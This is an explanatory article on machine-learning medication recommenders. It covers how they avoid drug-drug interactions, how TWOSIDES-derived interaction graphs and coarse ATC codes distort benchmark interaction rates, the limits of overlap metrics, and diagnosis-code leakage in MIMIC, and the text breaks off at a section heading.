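# Safe medication recommendation: how machine-learning systems limit drug interactions, and what that costs in accuracy

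## What a medication recommender does and why drug interactions matter

A medication recommender is a machine-learning model that takes a patient's record and outputs a set of drugs for the current hospital stay. Researchers design these models to help with prescribing, mainly for patients with several illnesses, who often need ten or more drugs. The more drugs a patient takes, the more likely two of them are to interact, meaning that one changes the effect or toxicity of the other. Many recommenders are therefore designed to avoid interacting pairs as well as to choose suitable drugs.

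### The record and its codes

An electronic health record holds what a hospital has written down about a patient, from test results to nursing notes. The standard recommender uses only lists of diagnosis, procedure and drug codes from each hospital stay. Researchers leave out laboratory values, free text and doses. Diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which gives each illness a short code. Procedure codes identify operations and other interventions.

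To classify drugs, most researchers use the World Health Organization's Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system, which has five levels. Paracetamol's full code is N02BE01, in which N stands for the nervous system, N02 for painkillers, N02B for non-opioid painkillers and fever reducers, and N02BE for a chemical family. Recommenders usually work at level 3, where the output would be "N02B" and a doctor would still have to pick the drug and the dose.

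The records mostly come from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, or from its successor, MIMIC-IV. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *SafeDrug*, started from 50,206 MIMIC-III encounters, discarded every patient with only one stay, and kept 14,995 stays by 6,350 patients. The average stay has 10.5 diagnoses and 11.4 of the 131 possible drug codes. The average patient has 2.37 stays, so the history available to the model is often a single earlier admission. Shang, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *GAMENet*, also limited the drug list to orders from the first 24 hours of a stay, reasoning that the full list can get very long and that the first day is often the most critical for treatment.

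### From codes to a list of drugs

Yang and colleagues define the recommender as a function of a patient's diagnosis and procedure lists, from the first hospital stay to the current one. For the current stay, it outputs a 1 or a 0 for each of 131 drug codes, where 1 means "prescribe". Yang and colleagues leave the drugs from earlier stays out of the input, while Shang and colleagues include them.

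The model first replaces each code with an embedding, a list of numbers (64 in both of these models) that training adjusts to make them useful for the task. It adds up the embeddings within each stay, combines the stays in order into one numerical summary of the patient, and uses that summary to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each drug. It recommends every drug that scores above a threshold, which both teams set at 0.5.

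Training a medication recommender requires a loss function, a formula that gives a single number for how far the model's scores are from the right answer. The drugs that clinicians actually prescribed serve as the right answer. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to lower the loss. The recommender therefore learns to imitate prescribers, and the loss doesn't measure whether the patient got better.

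Many of these models also use graphs. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them. It can represent drugs that interact, drugs that doctors have prescribed together, or the atoms of a molecule.

Shang and colleagues show the output of their model, GAMENet, for one real patient, who had a brain tumour, high blood lipids and gout. At the first stay, the doctors prescribed drugs from 15 level 3 codes. GAMENet listed 11 of these and nothing else. One of the four it missed was C10A, the lipid-lowering drugs. Shang and colleagues count this omission in the model's favour, because their interaction data link C10A with N02B, which the patient was also taking. They add that the doctors no longer prescribed C10A at the second stay, which may have been a correction. But the patient had high blood lipids, which C10A drugs treat. Whether the omission would make the patient safer depends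 on what the link between the two codes represents.

### Two kinds of interaction

Pharmacologists divide drug interactions into pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic ones. In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes the concentration of the other in the body. For example, omeprazole, a common drug against stomach acid, can inhibit liver enzymes that break down certain sedatives, so a patient who takes it with the sedative clonazepam may have more clonazepam in the blood at the same dose. In *City-wide Electronic Health Records Reveal Gender and Age Biases*, Correia, Kohler and colleagues (2018) found that these two drugs were by far the most frequent interacting pair in the public health system of Blumenau, Brazil, where 5,078 patients received both together within 18 months.

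In a pharmacodynamic interaction, the drugs' effects combine, even if their concentrations don't change. Aspirin stops blood platelets from clumping, and warfarin lowers the activity of the blood's clotting proteins. Either drug can cause bleeding in the stomach or gut, and the risks add up when a patient takes both. Drugs can also counteract each other, as when ibuprofen weakens aspirin's protection of the heart. Among the outpatients on painkillers in *From prescription patterns to drug safety*, 51.5% of potential interactions were pharmacodynamic and 27.5% were pharmacokinetic.

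Recommenders treat drug interactions as occurring between pairs of drugs. In *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, Ahmad Zuber, Che Roos and colleagues (2026) note that a list of n drugs contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. Five drugs make 10 pairs, eleven make 55 and twenty make 190. But some harms require more than two drugs. In *Potentially clinically significant drug-drug interactions in older patients admitted to the hospital*, Očovská, Maříková and Vlček (2023) traced five Czech hospital admissions to the combined effect of drugs that depress the central nervous system. In each case, the patient was taking at least three such drugs.

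Prescribing two drugs that interact is not always a mistake. Interaction lists include lithium and haloperidol, but psychiatrists sometimes prescribe them together because the combination has a modest benefit in schizoaffective disorder.

### How often interactions occur, and how often they do harm

Estimates of how many people take an interacting pair of drugs vary widely with the population and the list of interactions used. *Prevalence and differences in the co-administration of drugs known to interact* (Sánchez-Valle, Correia and colleagues, 2024) examined 18 months of records from Blumenau, Catalonia and Indianapolis. Between 10% and 12.5% of patients received at least one interacting pair, and among those over 75, the share was at least 20% in all three places.

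Drug interactions are much more common in patients who take many drugs, which doctors call polypharmacy. In *Polypharmacy, drug–drug interactions and adverse drug reactions in older Chinese cancer patients*, 39.5% of the patients with polypharmacy had a clinically significant interaction, against 9.2% of the others. Wannawichate and Limpawattana (2023), in *Potential Drug–Drug Interactions and Related Factors among Geriatric Outpatients*, found a major interaction in 36.8% of 10,877 older Thai outpatients, and polypharmacy multiplied the odds by 2.3 to 13.8. *Prevalence, predictors, and clinical relevance of drug–drug interactions in outpatient prescribing* found that in Iran, each additional drug on a prescription raised the expected number of interactions by about 0.4.

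The number of drugs a patient takes does not fully explain how many interactions occur. Sánchez-Valle and colleagues simulated patients who took as many drugs as the real ones, but with the drugs drawn at random from those in use in the same age group. Real prescriptions contained fewer interactions than the random ones for young patients, but more for patients over 40 (over 20 in Catalonia). This is probably because illnesses that occur together are treated with drugs that interact. If so, the drugs that suit an older patient are more likely than average to interact, which makes it harder for a recommender to find a combination that is both suitable and safe.

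All of these figures are for potential interactions, meaning pairs that some reference work lists as risky. Actual harm is much rarer. *Drug-drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that 70.1% of 1,186 admissions to three Australian hospitals involved a potential interaction and 42.6% a clinically relevant one, but an expert panel found actual harm in only 0.9%, or 11 admissions. Očovská and colleagues found a similar gap using a much stricter list of interactions. Of 812 older patients, 46% had a listed combination on arrival at hospital, and 4.3% had a matching symptom or abnormal laboratory value. Among the 240 combinations flagged for the risk of low potassium, the researchers found one abnormal blood test and no adverse events. They worked from hospital records and would have missed milder symptoms such as muscle weakness, so the true rate of harm is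 probably somewhat higher.

The harm from interactions is concentrated in a few kinds of combination. Of the 27 admissions to which interactions contributed in the Czech study, 19 were for bleeding. *The risk and cost of drug-drug interactions in an older population* (Hughes, Bennett and Cahir, 2025) studied 782 older people admitted to a Dublin hospital as emergencies, all taking two or more drugs. Of these, 40.4% were taking a pair that reference works class as severe. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds that a drug reaction led to the admission were practically the same with or without a severe pair (odds ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.28), but they were higher with pairs that increase bleeding risk (1.83, interval 1.35 to 2.44). The British pharmacy service SPS, in its summary of a related analysis, *Drug-drug interactions and the risk of adverse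 drug reaction-related hospital admissions*, gives an odds ratio of 2.78 for aspirin with warfarin. On this evidence, a method that removes interacting pairs without distinguishing between them could remove many pairs and prevent very little harm.

The coarse drug codes make this worse. Warfarin and the aspirin that patients take against clots both fall under B01A at level 3, so a benchmark that files them there gives them the same code and cannot register their dangerous interaction. The codes also rule out some easy remedies. Sánchez-Valle and colleagues calculated that replacing omeprazole with a close relative such as pantoprazole could cut the share of patients with an interaction by up to 21% in Blumenau and Catalonia, but a level 3 recommender cannot express the swap because both drugs belong to A02B.

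### From interaction checkers to recommenders

Hospitals first tried to prevent drug interactions with rule-based checkers, which look up the drugs on an order in a table and alert the doctor. Doctors override 55% to 98% of interaction alerts, according to the range cited by Sánchez-Valle and colleagues, often because the alerts don't take the patient into account. Recommenders instead propose the drug list themselves. LEAP (2017), by Yutao Zhang and colleagues, used only data from the current hospital stay. GAMENet (2018) added the patient's history and interaction data, and SafeDrug (2021) let the user set an interaction level in advance. Language models followed in 2024. By late 2025, Normand, Borsi and colleagues had tested one on the records of 277 real patients, using it to review existing prescriptions (*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*,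 2025). Evidence that these systems benefit patients has lagged behind their development. Ahmad Zuber and colleagues found only ten studies that met their criteria, and concluded that decision support had not become correspondingly more reliable as models grew more complex.

### A toy patient

An invented example shows how the recommender's two jobs conflict. The model has already scored each of the five possible drugs.

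| Drug | Score | Interacts with | In the actual prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | B and C | yes |
| B | 0.80 | A | yes |
| C | 0.70 | A | yes |
| D | 0.40 | none | no |
| E | 0.35 | none | no |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model recommends A, B and C, the same three drugs the doctor prescribed. A common loss function, binary cross-entropy, sums −ln(score) for each drug in the actual prescription and −ln(1 − score) for each of the others. Here the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.36 + 0.51 + 0.43, or about 1.63. Further training would lower it by pushing the scores of A, B and C towards 1 and those of D and E towards 0.

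The list matches the doctor's prescription exactly, but two of its three pairs interact, A with B and A with C. That is a much higher share than in the actual prescriptions in Yang and colleagues' MIMIC-III data, where about 8% of pairs interact. A list without interactions has to leave out either A, the drug with the highest score, or both B and C. D and E could be added to any list without causing an interaction, but the doctor ordered neither.

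## What the benchmarks count as an interaction

The toy example stated which drugs interact. A real benchmark takes this from an interaction graph, a table with a row and a column for every drug or drug code, with a 1 where two interact and a 0 everywhere else. Most researchers derive the graph from TWOSIDES, a database of side effects that appear unusually often in reports about patients taking a particular pair of drugs. A 1 is therefore a statistical signal after several rounds of processing, and the choices made in that processing largely determine how many 1s the table contains.

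### From adverse-event reports to TWOSIDES

Doctors, patients and drug companies send reports of suspected side effects to regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. A report lists the drugs the patient was taking, what went wrong, and usually the reasons for taking the drugs. It doesn't establish which drug, if any, caused the problem.

In 2012, Nicholas Tatonetti and colleagues published TWOSIDES, which they built from such reports. A basic statistic in this kind of work is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose that 1,000 reports name both drug X and drug Y, and 40 of them (4%) mention kidney failure. If only 1% of comparable reports without the pair mention it, the ratio is 4, which suggests that the combination may damage the kidneys.

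Comparable reports are hard to find. Diabetes often damages the kidneys, so kidney failure will be common in reports that list insulin and a blood pressure drug, even if the two drugs do no harm together. This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor, here diabetes, leads to both the prescriptions and the side effect. The reports rarely describe the patient well enough for researchers to adjust for such factors directly, so Tatonetti and colleagues used the other drugs and the illnesses listed in each report as a stand-in. They matched reports that list a pair of drugs with reports that are similar in their other drugs and illnesses, so that diabetics are mostly compared with other diabetics. They also tried to exclude side effects that one of the two drugs would explain by itself.

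Matching accounts only for differences that the listed drugs and illnesses reveal, and two patients with identical lists can still differ in how ill they are. Matching also can't correct for unreported cases. Mild reactions often go unreported, while well-known interactions attract more reports because doctors are more likely to report a reaction they have heard of. People also don't report taking both drugs and feeling fine, so the reports don't show how risky the pair is. In *IngMamba*, a draft paper on a recommender that uses TWOSIDES, Fan, Li and Zhu (2026) acknowledge that the database inherits these reporting biases and that their graphs miss rare and undocumented interactions.

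### From side effects to a yes-or-no link

TWOSIDES covers more than a thousand kinds of side effect, many of them minor, so researchers filter it before using it. Yang and colleagues, who built SafeDrug, kept what they call the top 40 "severity types" but don't explain how they ranked severity. To make the graph sparser and more reliable, Fan, Li and Zhu kept the top 60 side effects, dropped drug pairs with a frequency below 15, and then took at most the 1,000 most frequent pairs. But this cap means that any pair ranked below the top 1,000 counts as a non-interaction, regardless of the evidence for it.

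Researchers then use a second table to convert each drug's chemical identifier in TWOSIDES to its ATC codes. They shorten these codes to level 3 and enter a 1 between two codes if any remaining drug pair has one drug under each. The resulting graph leaves out the name of the side effect, the strength of the signal and the number of reports behind it.

Shang and colleagues defended GAMENet's omission of a patient's lipid-lowering drugs (C10A) by citing a link with the painkillers in N02B. In a graph built as above, such a link means that for at least one pair of drugs, one from each group, reports listing both mentioned one of the selected side effects more often than expected. C10A includes statins, fibrates and several other kinds of drug, and N02B includes both paracetamol and aspirin used as a painkiller. The link could therefore come from drugs this patient wasn't taking, so it is very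 weak evidence that leaving out C10A made the patient safer.

### Two graphs from one hospital

Two interaction graphs built for MIMIC-III show how much these choices matter. SafeDrug's graph has 448 links among 131 level 3 codes. *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes FLAME, a recommender based on a language model. FLAME's graph also starts from TWOSIDES, but it links single drugs, identified by their numbers in the reference database DrugBank. *From Scores to Safe Sets* (Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026), which reused FLAME's graph, reports 1,425 links among 151 drugs.

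The density of a graph is the number of links divided by the number of possible pairs.

| Graph | Units | Possible pairs | Links | Density | Interaction rate of actual prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrug | 131 level 3 codes | 8,515 | 448 | 5.3% | 8.08% |
| FLAME | 151 single drugs | 11,325 | 1,425 | 12.6% | 13.69% |

Density is also the interaction rate to expect from a list of drugs drawn at random, so on both graphs doctors prescribe linked pairs more often than they would by chance. The two rates can differ because density counts every pair once, while the rate in prescriptions counts a pair each time a patient receives it. For example, four drugs form six pairs, and if only one pair is linked, the density is 17%. But if every patient gets the two linked drugs and one other, a third of the prescribed pairs are linked.

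Commonly prescribed pairs might have more links for at least two reasons. First, Sánchez-Valle and colleagues' simulations, described in the previous section, suggest that illnesses that occur together are treated with drugs that interact. Second, a combination that many people take generates many reports, so any signal, real or spurious, reaches statistical significance more easily. A filter that keeps the most frequent pairs strengthens this second effect.

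So interaction rates from different graphs can't be compared. A recommender with a rate of 10% would do worse than the doctors on SafeDrug's graph, where their rate is 8.08%, and better than them on FLAME's, where it is 13.69%. The number of linked pairs per patient differs even more, because FLAME's patients also have longer drug lists. At those rates, a patient with 11 codes, about the average in SafeDrug's data, has about 4 linked pairs, while a patient with 23 drugs, about the average in FLAME's, has about 35. Both sets of patients come from the same Boston hospital, and neither count measures how many of them were harmed.

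The interaction rate can change even when the recommendations stay the same. Fan, Li and Zhu scored their model's output for MIMIC-IV on two graphs. The rate was 9.48% on the graph linking level 3 codes and 20.63% on the graph linking active ingredients, and they warn readers against comparing the two. The ingredient graph is much denser, and breaking the codes down into ingredients also changes which pairs there are to count.

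### When a missing link counts as safe

Yang and colleagues define a 0 in their table as "a safe co-prescription". A pair of drugs can get a 0 because they are harmless together, but also because too few people took both for a signal to appear, because the filter removed the signal, or because one of the drugs is missing from TWOSIDES. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2026) state in *HADRec* that a drug without an interaction profile in TWOSIDES gets a 0 with every other drug.

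Counting only reported interactions makes drugs with few reports look safe. A newly approved drug with no reports adds no linked pairs, so a model trained to avoid links may favor it over an older drug whose interactions doctors know and can monitor, even though a cautious doctor would often choose the older one.

Many researchers have tried to predict the missing interactions, usually by training a model on known interactions and drug properties. *OpenDDI* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 such models on a common benchmark. One experiment withheld 30% of the drugs from training and tested six of the models on interactions involving those drugs. The models had to name the type of interaction, with 86 types in one dataset and 174 in another. On the first dataset, the model that had done best with familiar drugs fell from a score of 89.6 to 41.9. CASTER, which handled unfamiliar drugs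 best, fell from 87.7 to 68.5 on the first dataset and from 77.8 to 55.8 on the second. Prediction is therefore least reliable for drugs missing from the existing data, where it is most needed.

### When one pair of drugs links two whole groups

Benchmarks can also make the opposite error and record an interaction where there is none, because a single interacting pair is enough to mark two whole groups of drugs as interacting. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeRx-Agent* that level 3 codes therefore make prescriptions look more dangerous than they are. Their system, in which several language-model agents propose and check drugs, uses level 4 codes instead.

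By one count, the ATC system has 248 groups at level 3, 840 at level 4 and 5,495 single substances. The average level 3 group therefore contains about 22 substances, so two such groups form about 490 pairs with one drug from each group, and a single interacting pair is enough to link the groups. The average level 4 group has between six and seven substances, and two groups form about 43 pairs. If one in a thousand drug pairs interacted at random, 39% of the pairs of level 3 groups would be linked, but only 4% of the pairs of level 4 groups. Grouping inflates the number of links less than this in practice, because related drugs often share their interactions and no hospital uses all 5,495 substances.

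Wang, Wu and colleagues measured the effect on hospital data by calculating a rate with level 4 codes, then again after replacing each code with its level 3 parent. The rate rose from 24.60% to 59.12% on MIMIC-III and from 30.13% to 63.98% on MIMIC-IV. The level 4 figures match those they report for the actual prescriptions, so this seems to be a test of what doctors ordered and not of any model's output.

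The paper defines these percentages in two ways. One table caption describes them as the share of patients with at least one interaction. The appendix divides the number of interacting drug pairs in the proposed list by the total number of drug pairs in the actual prescription. For the actual prescription itself, this is the ordinary interaction rate. The appendix is probably right, because the MIMIC-III test had 901 patients and no whole number of patients out of 901 comes to 24.60%.

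If so, 59% of the drug pairs that doctors prescribed interact at level 3, compared with the 8% that Yang and colleagues found using the same database, code level and hospital. The two teams selected different patients, but the gap probably comes mainly from how they filtered interactions. Wang, Wu and colleagues link two codes if TWOSIDES records any interaction between a drug in one and a drug in the other, while Yang and colleagues counted only 40 types of side effect. This filter may well matter more than the code level, since FLAME's graph involves no grouping and is still more than twice as dense as SafeDrug's.

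The experiment shows that level 3 and level 4 codes give very different answers, but it doesn't show that level 3 codes overstate risk. The difference was almost inevitable, because merging level 4 codes into their parents keeps nearly all the existing links and adds many new ones. Showing that the new links are false would require checking them against interactions between single drugs, and the paper reports no such check. The general argument that grouping drugs overstates risk is still convincing, because two groups are linked whenever a drug in one interacts with a drug in the other. The argument also applies to level 4. For example, the antibiotic clarithromycin can raise the concentration of simvastatin, a statin, to dangerous levels. At level 4, the statins share one code and clarithromycin's group, the macrolides, shares another. A link between these codes would also count as an interaction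 for a patient taking pravastatin with azithromycin, which belong to the same groups but don't interact in this way.

Level 3 codes can also hide risk, because drugs that interact, such as warfarin and low-dose aspirin, can share a code. Those two have different codes at level 4, so a benchmark using that level could register their interaction. Omeprazole and pantoprazole share a code even at level 4, so level 4 codes still can't represent the swap between them.

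Models predict finer codes less accurately, which helps to explain why most benchmarks have stayed with the coarse ones. When Wang, Wu and colleagues retrained SafeDrug to predict level 4 codes on MIMIC-III, its Jaccard similarity to the actual prescriptions was 0.19, compared with 0.52 for level 3 codes in the original paper. Some of that drop is due to the much smaller set of patients, but the right subgroup is also harder to predict than the right group.

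### When every link weighs the same

A yes-or-no link gives a drug pair that can cause a fatal haemorrhage the same weight as one that causes mild drowsiness. A medication list with two drowsiness pairs therefore has twice the interaction rate of an equally long list with one haemorrhage pair, although few doctors would consider it more dangerous. Filtering for severe side effects reduces this problem if the severity ranking is sound, but all pairs that pass the filter still count equally.

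Wang, Wu and colleagues also calculate a version of their rate that weights each link by how often the interaction appears in TWOSIDES. Weighting lowers the rate for actual prescriptions from 24.60% to 15.07% on MIMIC-III and from 30.13% to 18.43% on MIMIC-IV. The weights don't measure severity, because a mild reaction between two popular drugs can produce more reports than a deadly one between two rare drugs. Each link's weight is also a sum over all the drug pairs that fall under its two codes, so codes that cover many drugs tend to have heavier links.

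Drugs.com, a public drug information site, rates interactions as major, moderate or minor, and Correia and colleagues used its ratings in their study of the Brazilian city of Blumenau. A major rating means that the risk outweighs the benefit and doctors should avoid the combination. For a minor interaction, the site advises assessing the risk, considering an alternative and perhaps monitoring the patient. A graph with ratings like these would let a recommender exclude major pairs and accept minor ones, but its quality would depend on the people who assign the ratings.

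### How far interaction databases agree

Pharmacists and other experts maintain several lists of drug interactions. Researchers use DrugBank most freely, and hospitals buy commercial databases for their prescribing software. The lists disagree about which drug pairs to include, though they would seem a safer basis for a benchmark than statistical signals.

Correia and colleagues tried version 5.0 of DrugBank, which had far more interactions than the 2011 release, but Drugs.com did not confirm many of those that ranked highest in their analysis. They went back to the 2011 release, which had fewer interactions, but ones that a second source had rated. Commercial databases also vary substantially in coverage, according to Fan, Li and Zhu, who cite a comparison of three by Fung and colleagues (2017). A hospital's choice of database therefore affects which drug combinations its doctors get warnings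 about. Benchmarks built on different commercial databases would probably also rank some recommenders differently, though nobody seems to have tested that directly.

The datasets that researchers use to train interaction predictors vary just as much. Jin and colleagues describe two older yes-or-no datasets: ZhangDDI, with 48,548 interactions among 548 drugs (32% of possible pairs), and ChCh-Miner, with 48,514 among 1,514 drugs (4%). A drug can therefore look quite harmless or quite dangerous depending on which other drugs the compilers included. The difference doesn't prove that the two datasets contradict each other on any given pair, because a dataset limited to popular, well-studied drugs will naturally have a higher share of interacting pairs.

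To overcome this, OpenDDI combines information from 12 databases into three new datasets. The one that records only whether two drugs interact has about 2.5 million interactions among 14,090 drugs, roughly seven times as many drugs as any of the older datasets the paper lists. (Jin and colleagues advertise more than 5.3 million interactions across 34,000 drugs, but those totals add up the three datasets, which probably overlap a great deal.) Only 2.6% of the possible drug pairs are listed as interacting. With so many obscure drugs included, a large part of the remaining 97.4% must be pairs that nobody has ever studied, so the larger dataset makes the problem of missing links more visible but doesn't solve it.

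When compilers pool data, they must also decide how to handle doubtful cases. Jin and colleagues used language models to supply the uncertain labels. This could introduce errors that are hard to trace, and their experiments suggest that such errors would hurt prediction. When they deliberately corrupted some of the labels, every predictor they tested performed much worse, and performance kept falling as the share of wrong labels grew. Corrupting the drug descriptions did much less damage.

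## What the benchmarks count as a correct prescription

Benchmarks treat the actual prescription as the correct answer in both training and testing, so a model scores well if its list overlaps with what the doctors ordered. Whether a close match is also a good prescription depends on what that answer includes and what information the model was given.

### How benchmarks measure overlap

The toy patient's doctor prescribed drugs A, B and C. Suppose a recommender proposes B, C and D, no two of which interact. The two lists share B and C, and together they contain four different drugs.

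| Measure | Definition | Toy patient |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | drugs in both lists ÷ drugs in either list | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Precision | drugs in both lists ÷ drugs recommended | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Recall | drugs in both lists ÷ drugs actually prescribed | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.67 |

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. For a single prescription, it equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity, so the two measures always rank lists in the same order. Averages over many patients need not follow the formulas that hold for one prescription. *ARMED* (Chung, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 0.49, a recall of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.51 for a recommender built on a language model. The harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 0.55, but the reported F1 is an average of the scores for each hospital stay. The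 model recommended an average of 14.7 drug groups per stay, of which 7.1 matched the actual prescription and 7.5 did not. It missed another 5.5 that were prescribed.

All four measures give every drug the same weight. If A were the antibiotic for a patient's blood poisoning and C a laxative, the model would get the same scores whether it left out A or C.

Unlike the other four measures, the area under the precision-recall curve (PRAUC) does not depend on the threshold that turns scores into a list. To calculate it, Yang and colleagues rank all the drugs by score. At each rank k, they multiply the precision of the top k drugs by the increase in recall from the k-th drug. They then add up the products for all ranks. The toy model ranks A, B and C above D and E, so its PRAUC is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. If D moved up to third place, C would come fourth, where the precision is 3/4, and the PRAUC would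 fall to 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.92.

### From agreement to quality

To conclude that a drug list is good because it matches the doctor's, one has to assume that the doctor's prescription was right, that no other set of drugs would have been as good, that the model's inputs were available when the doctor ordered the drugs, and that the answer key records a single decision. If all four assumptions were true, any departure from the actual prescription would be an error.

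Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the interacting pairs in their data may be doctors' mistakes. A model that avoids such a mistake still loses points. GAMENet, for example, scored lower for omitting the lipid-lowering drugs, even if omitting them was a correction. MIMIC doesn't include an expert judgment of each prescription, so researchers can't tell how often models lose points this way.

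Many other entries in the key are reasonable but involve little judgement. To build a different kind of benchmark, *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort hospital orders into three types: new drugs given in response to an event during the stay, drugs the patient already took at home, and routine orders such as vitamins, vaccines and heparin to prevent clots. It kept only the moments when doctors had ordered at least one drug of the first type. The standard benchmarks keep everything, so a model can probably match a fair part of each list just by learning what most inpatients get.

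### When several prescriptions are equally good

Chen and colleagues point out that many decisions have more than one acceptable answer. For heart failure, a doctor might prescribe metoprolol or carvedilol, and a model that recommends the one the doctor didn't prescribe would lose points for a reasonable choice.

Coarse codes let the usual benchmarks accept some substitutes. Metoprolol and carvedilol are both beta blockers and share the level 3 code C07A, so either would get full credit. Many patients with high blood pressure could also take either an ACE inhibitor (C09A) or a calcium channel blocker (C08C), but these have different codes. If a model picks the one the doctor didn't prescribe, the benchmarks count one extra drug and one missing drug.

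These penalties add up quickly. Suppose the doctor prescribed 11 drug groups and a second, equally good doctor would have replaced three of them with others. The two lists share 8 groups out of 14, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.57, not far above SafeDrug's 0.52. A model can hardly be expected to agree with a doctor more than other doctors do, but Yang and colleagues don't report how closely two doctors agree when they prescribe independently for the same patients. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether 0.52 is mediocre or close to the practical maximum.

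RxEval avoids the problem by using multiple-choice questions. Each question lists the drugs that the doctors ordered at a given moment, along with five wrong options. A language model creates each wrong option by writing out the reasoning behind a correct drug and then changing one step. If the change removes a penicillin allergy, for instance, the reasoning might lead to amoxicillin-clavulanate, which would suit a similar patient without the allergy. A physician reviewed 95 of these options and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate and the rest debatable.

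This makes the wrong answers reliably wrong, but the right answers are still whatever the doctors ordered, except for orders that Chen and colleagues discarded because a language model couldn't justify them from the record. The format also makes the task easier in one respect, because it requires choosing from about seven options rather than writing a prescription from scratch.

### Diagnosis codes from after discharge

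According to the MIMIC-III *diagnoses icd* documentation, the hospital generates a stay's diagnosis codes for billing when the stay ends. The MIMIC-IV *diagnoses_icd* page adds that trained staff determine the codes by reading the signed clinical notes. A hospital could therefore give a recommender these codes as input only after the patient had left.

Leakage occurs when a model uses information from after the moment of prediction, which can make it look far better than it would be in practice. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained simple models to predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay. On MIMIC-IV, the models reached an AUROC of about 0.97, higher than published models that used much more of the record. (AUROC is the chance that a model gives a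 randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived.) The most predictive codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 92 studies that used MIMIC to predict same-stay outcomes, 37 of which used that stay's diagnosis codes.

Their experiment was about deaths, so it doesn't show how much medication recommenders gain from leakage, but they could gain from diagnoses made after admission. If a patient catches pneumonia on the fifth day and gets antibiotics, the pneumonia code goes into the input and the antibiotics into the list of correct drugs, as though the doctors had known about the pneumonia on arrival. Some codes even reveal what kind of drug the patient was given. The version of ICD used in MIMIC-III, for example, has a code for harm from anticoagulants (E934.2).

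Procedure codes, the other standard input, raise the same problem. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents that design clinical models use information from the future. Its MIMIC-IV task is to predict death 24 hours after admission, and it counts procedures and length of stay as leaks. The gap in time is especially wide in GAMENet, because its answer key covers only the first 24 hours of drug orders while its inputs include codes from the whole stay.

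The leak is probably less serious for prescribing than for predicting deaths. A doctor who orders antibiotics for pneumonia knows or suspects that the patient has it, so the final code is often a fair stand-in for what the doctor knew. Ramadan and colleagues accept that chronic illnesses recorded at earlier visits, such as diabetes, count as known on arrival, and that doctors recognise a broken limb or a burn soon afterwards. In real use, doctors could also enter their working diagnoses, but these would be vaguer than the final codes, and a model trained on final codes would probably do worse with them.

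Researchers can't easily remove the leak from MIMIC because its diagnosis codes have no timestamps and, as Bao and colleagues note, it has no marker for conditions present on admission. Even where hospitals have such markers, staff add them after coding the diagnoses, as Ramadan and colleagues point out. Using only codes from earlier stays would usually avoid the leak, but the model would then have no diagnoses for new patients and no information about why returning patients were admitted again.

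The codes can also be wrong. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) warns that hospitals record some diagnoses too rarely and others too often, and that a code may stand for an illness the doctors considered and then ruled out.

### One label for a whole stay

Chen and colleagues criticize the standard benchmarks mainly for merging all the prescriptions of a hospital stay into one label. Doctors order drugs many times during a stay, as test results come in and the patient gets better or worse. In MIMIC-IV, two sets of drugs ordered at different times in the same stay have an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.054.

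That figure shows that a stay contains many separate decisions, but not that the patient's treatment changes almost completely from one to the next. If a doctor orders four drugs on Monday and adds two more on Wednesday while the first four continue, the two sets of orders have no drugs in common, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. Yet four of the six drugs the patient takes on Wednesday are the same as before.

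Merging the decisions misrepresents the treatment whenever one drug replaces another. For example, a doctor may start a broad antibiotic, then switch to a better one from a different group after getting the laboratory results. The label includes both, so a model gets a perfect score for recommending them together, which the doctor never did, and a lower score for recommending only the better one. Two drugs can also count as an interacting pair in the actual prescription even though the patient never took them at the same time. GAMENet avoids much of this by using only the first 24 hours, but ignores later decisions.

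Level 3 codes hide other differences that matter for safety. Heparin and enoxaparin, two drugs against blood clots, share the code B01A. According to Chen and colleagues, only heparin is safe in severe kidney failure. Some doctors give these patients a reduced dose of enoxaparin, but the label doesn't include the dose either. Dose can matter a lot. For example, methotrexate is taken by mouth at low doses for rheumatoid arthritis and given into a vein at high doses as chemotherapy.

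Each question in RxEval concerns one moment in a hospital stay. The model reads a description of the patient before admission, followed by the test results, scans, procedures and drug orders up to that moment, and must choose specific drugs with a dose and a route. The benchmark has 1,547 questions about 584 MIMIC-IV patients and covers 969 drugs. Chen and colleagues tested 16 language models on it. One of them, GPT-5-Mini, had an F1 of 71.3 with all of this information, 62.9 without the description of the patient, and 63.9 without the events of the stay.

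RxEval may have some leakage. A language model extracts the patient's background from clinical notes, and its instructions allow it to look for home medications in the account of the hospital stay. If it lists a drug started in hospital as a home medication, the background will contain part of the answer.

The older approach is still in use. In October 2026, five months after RxEval came out, Chung and colleagues tested ARMED by giving it all the diagnoses from a MIMIC-IV stay and having it output level 3 codes.

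### Repeating the last prescription

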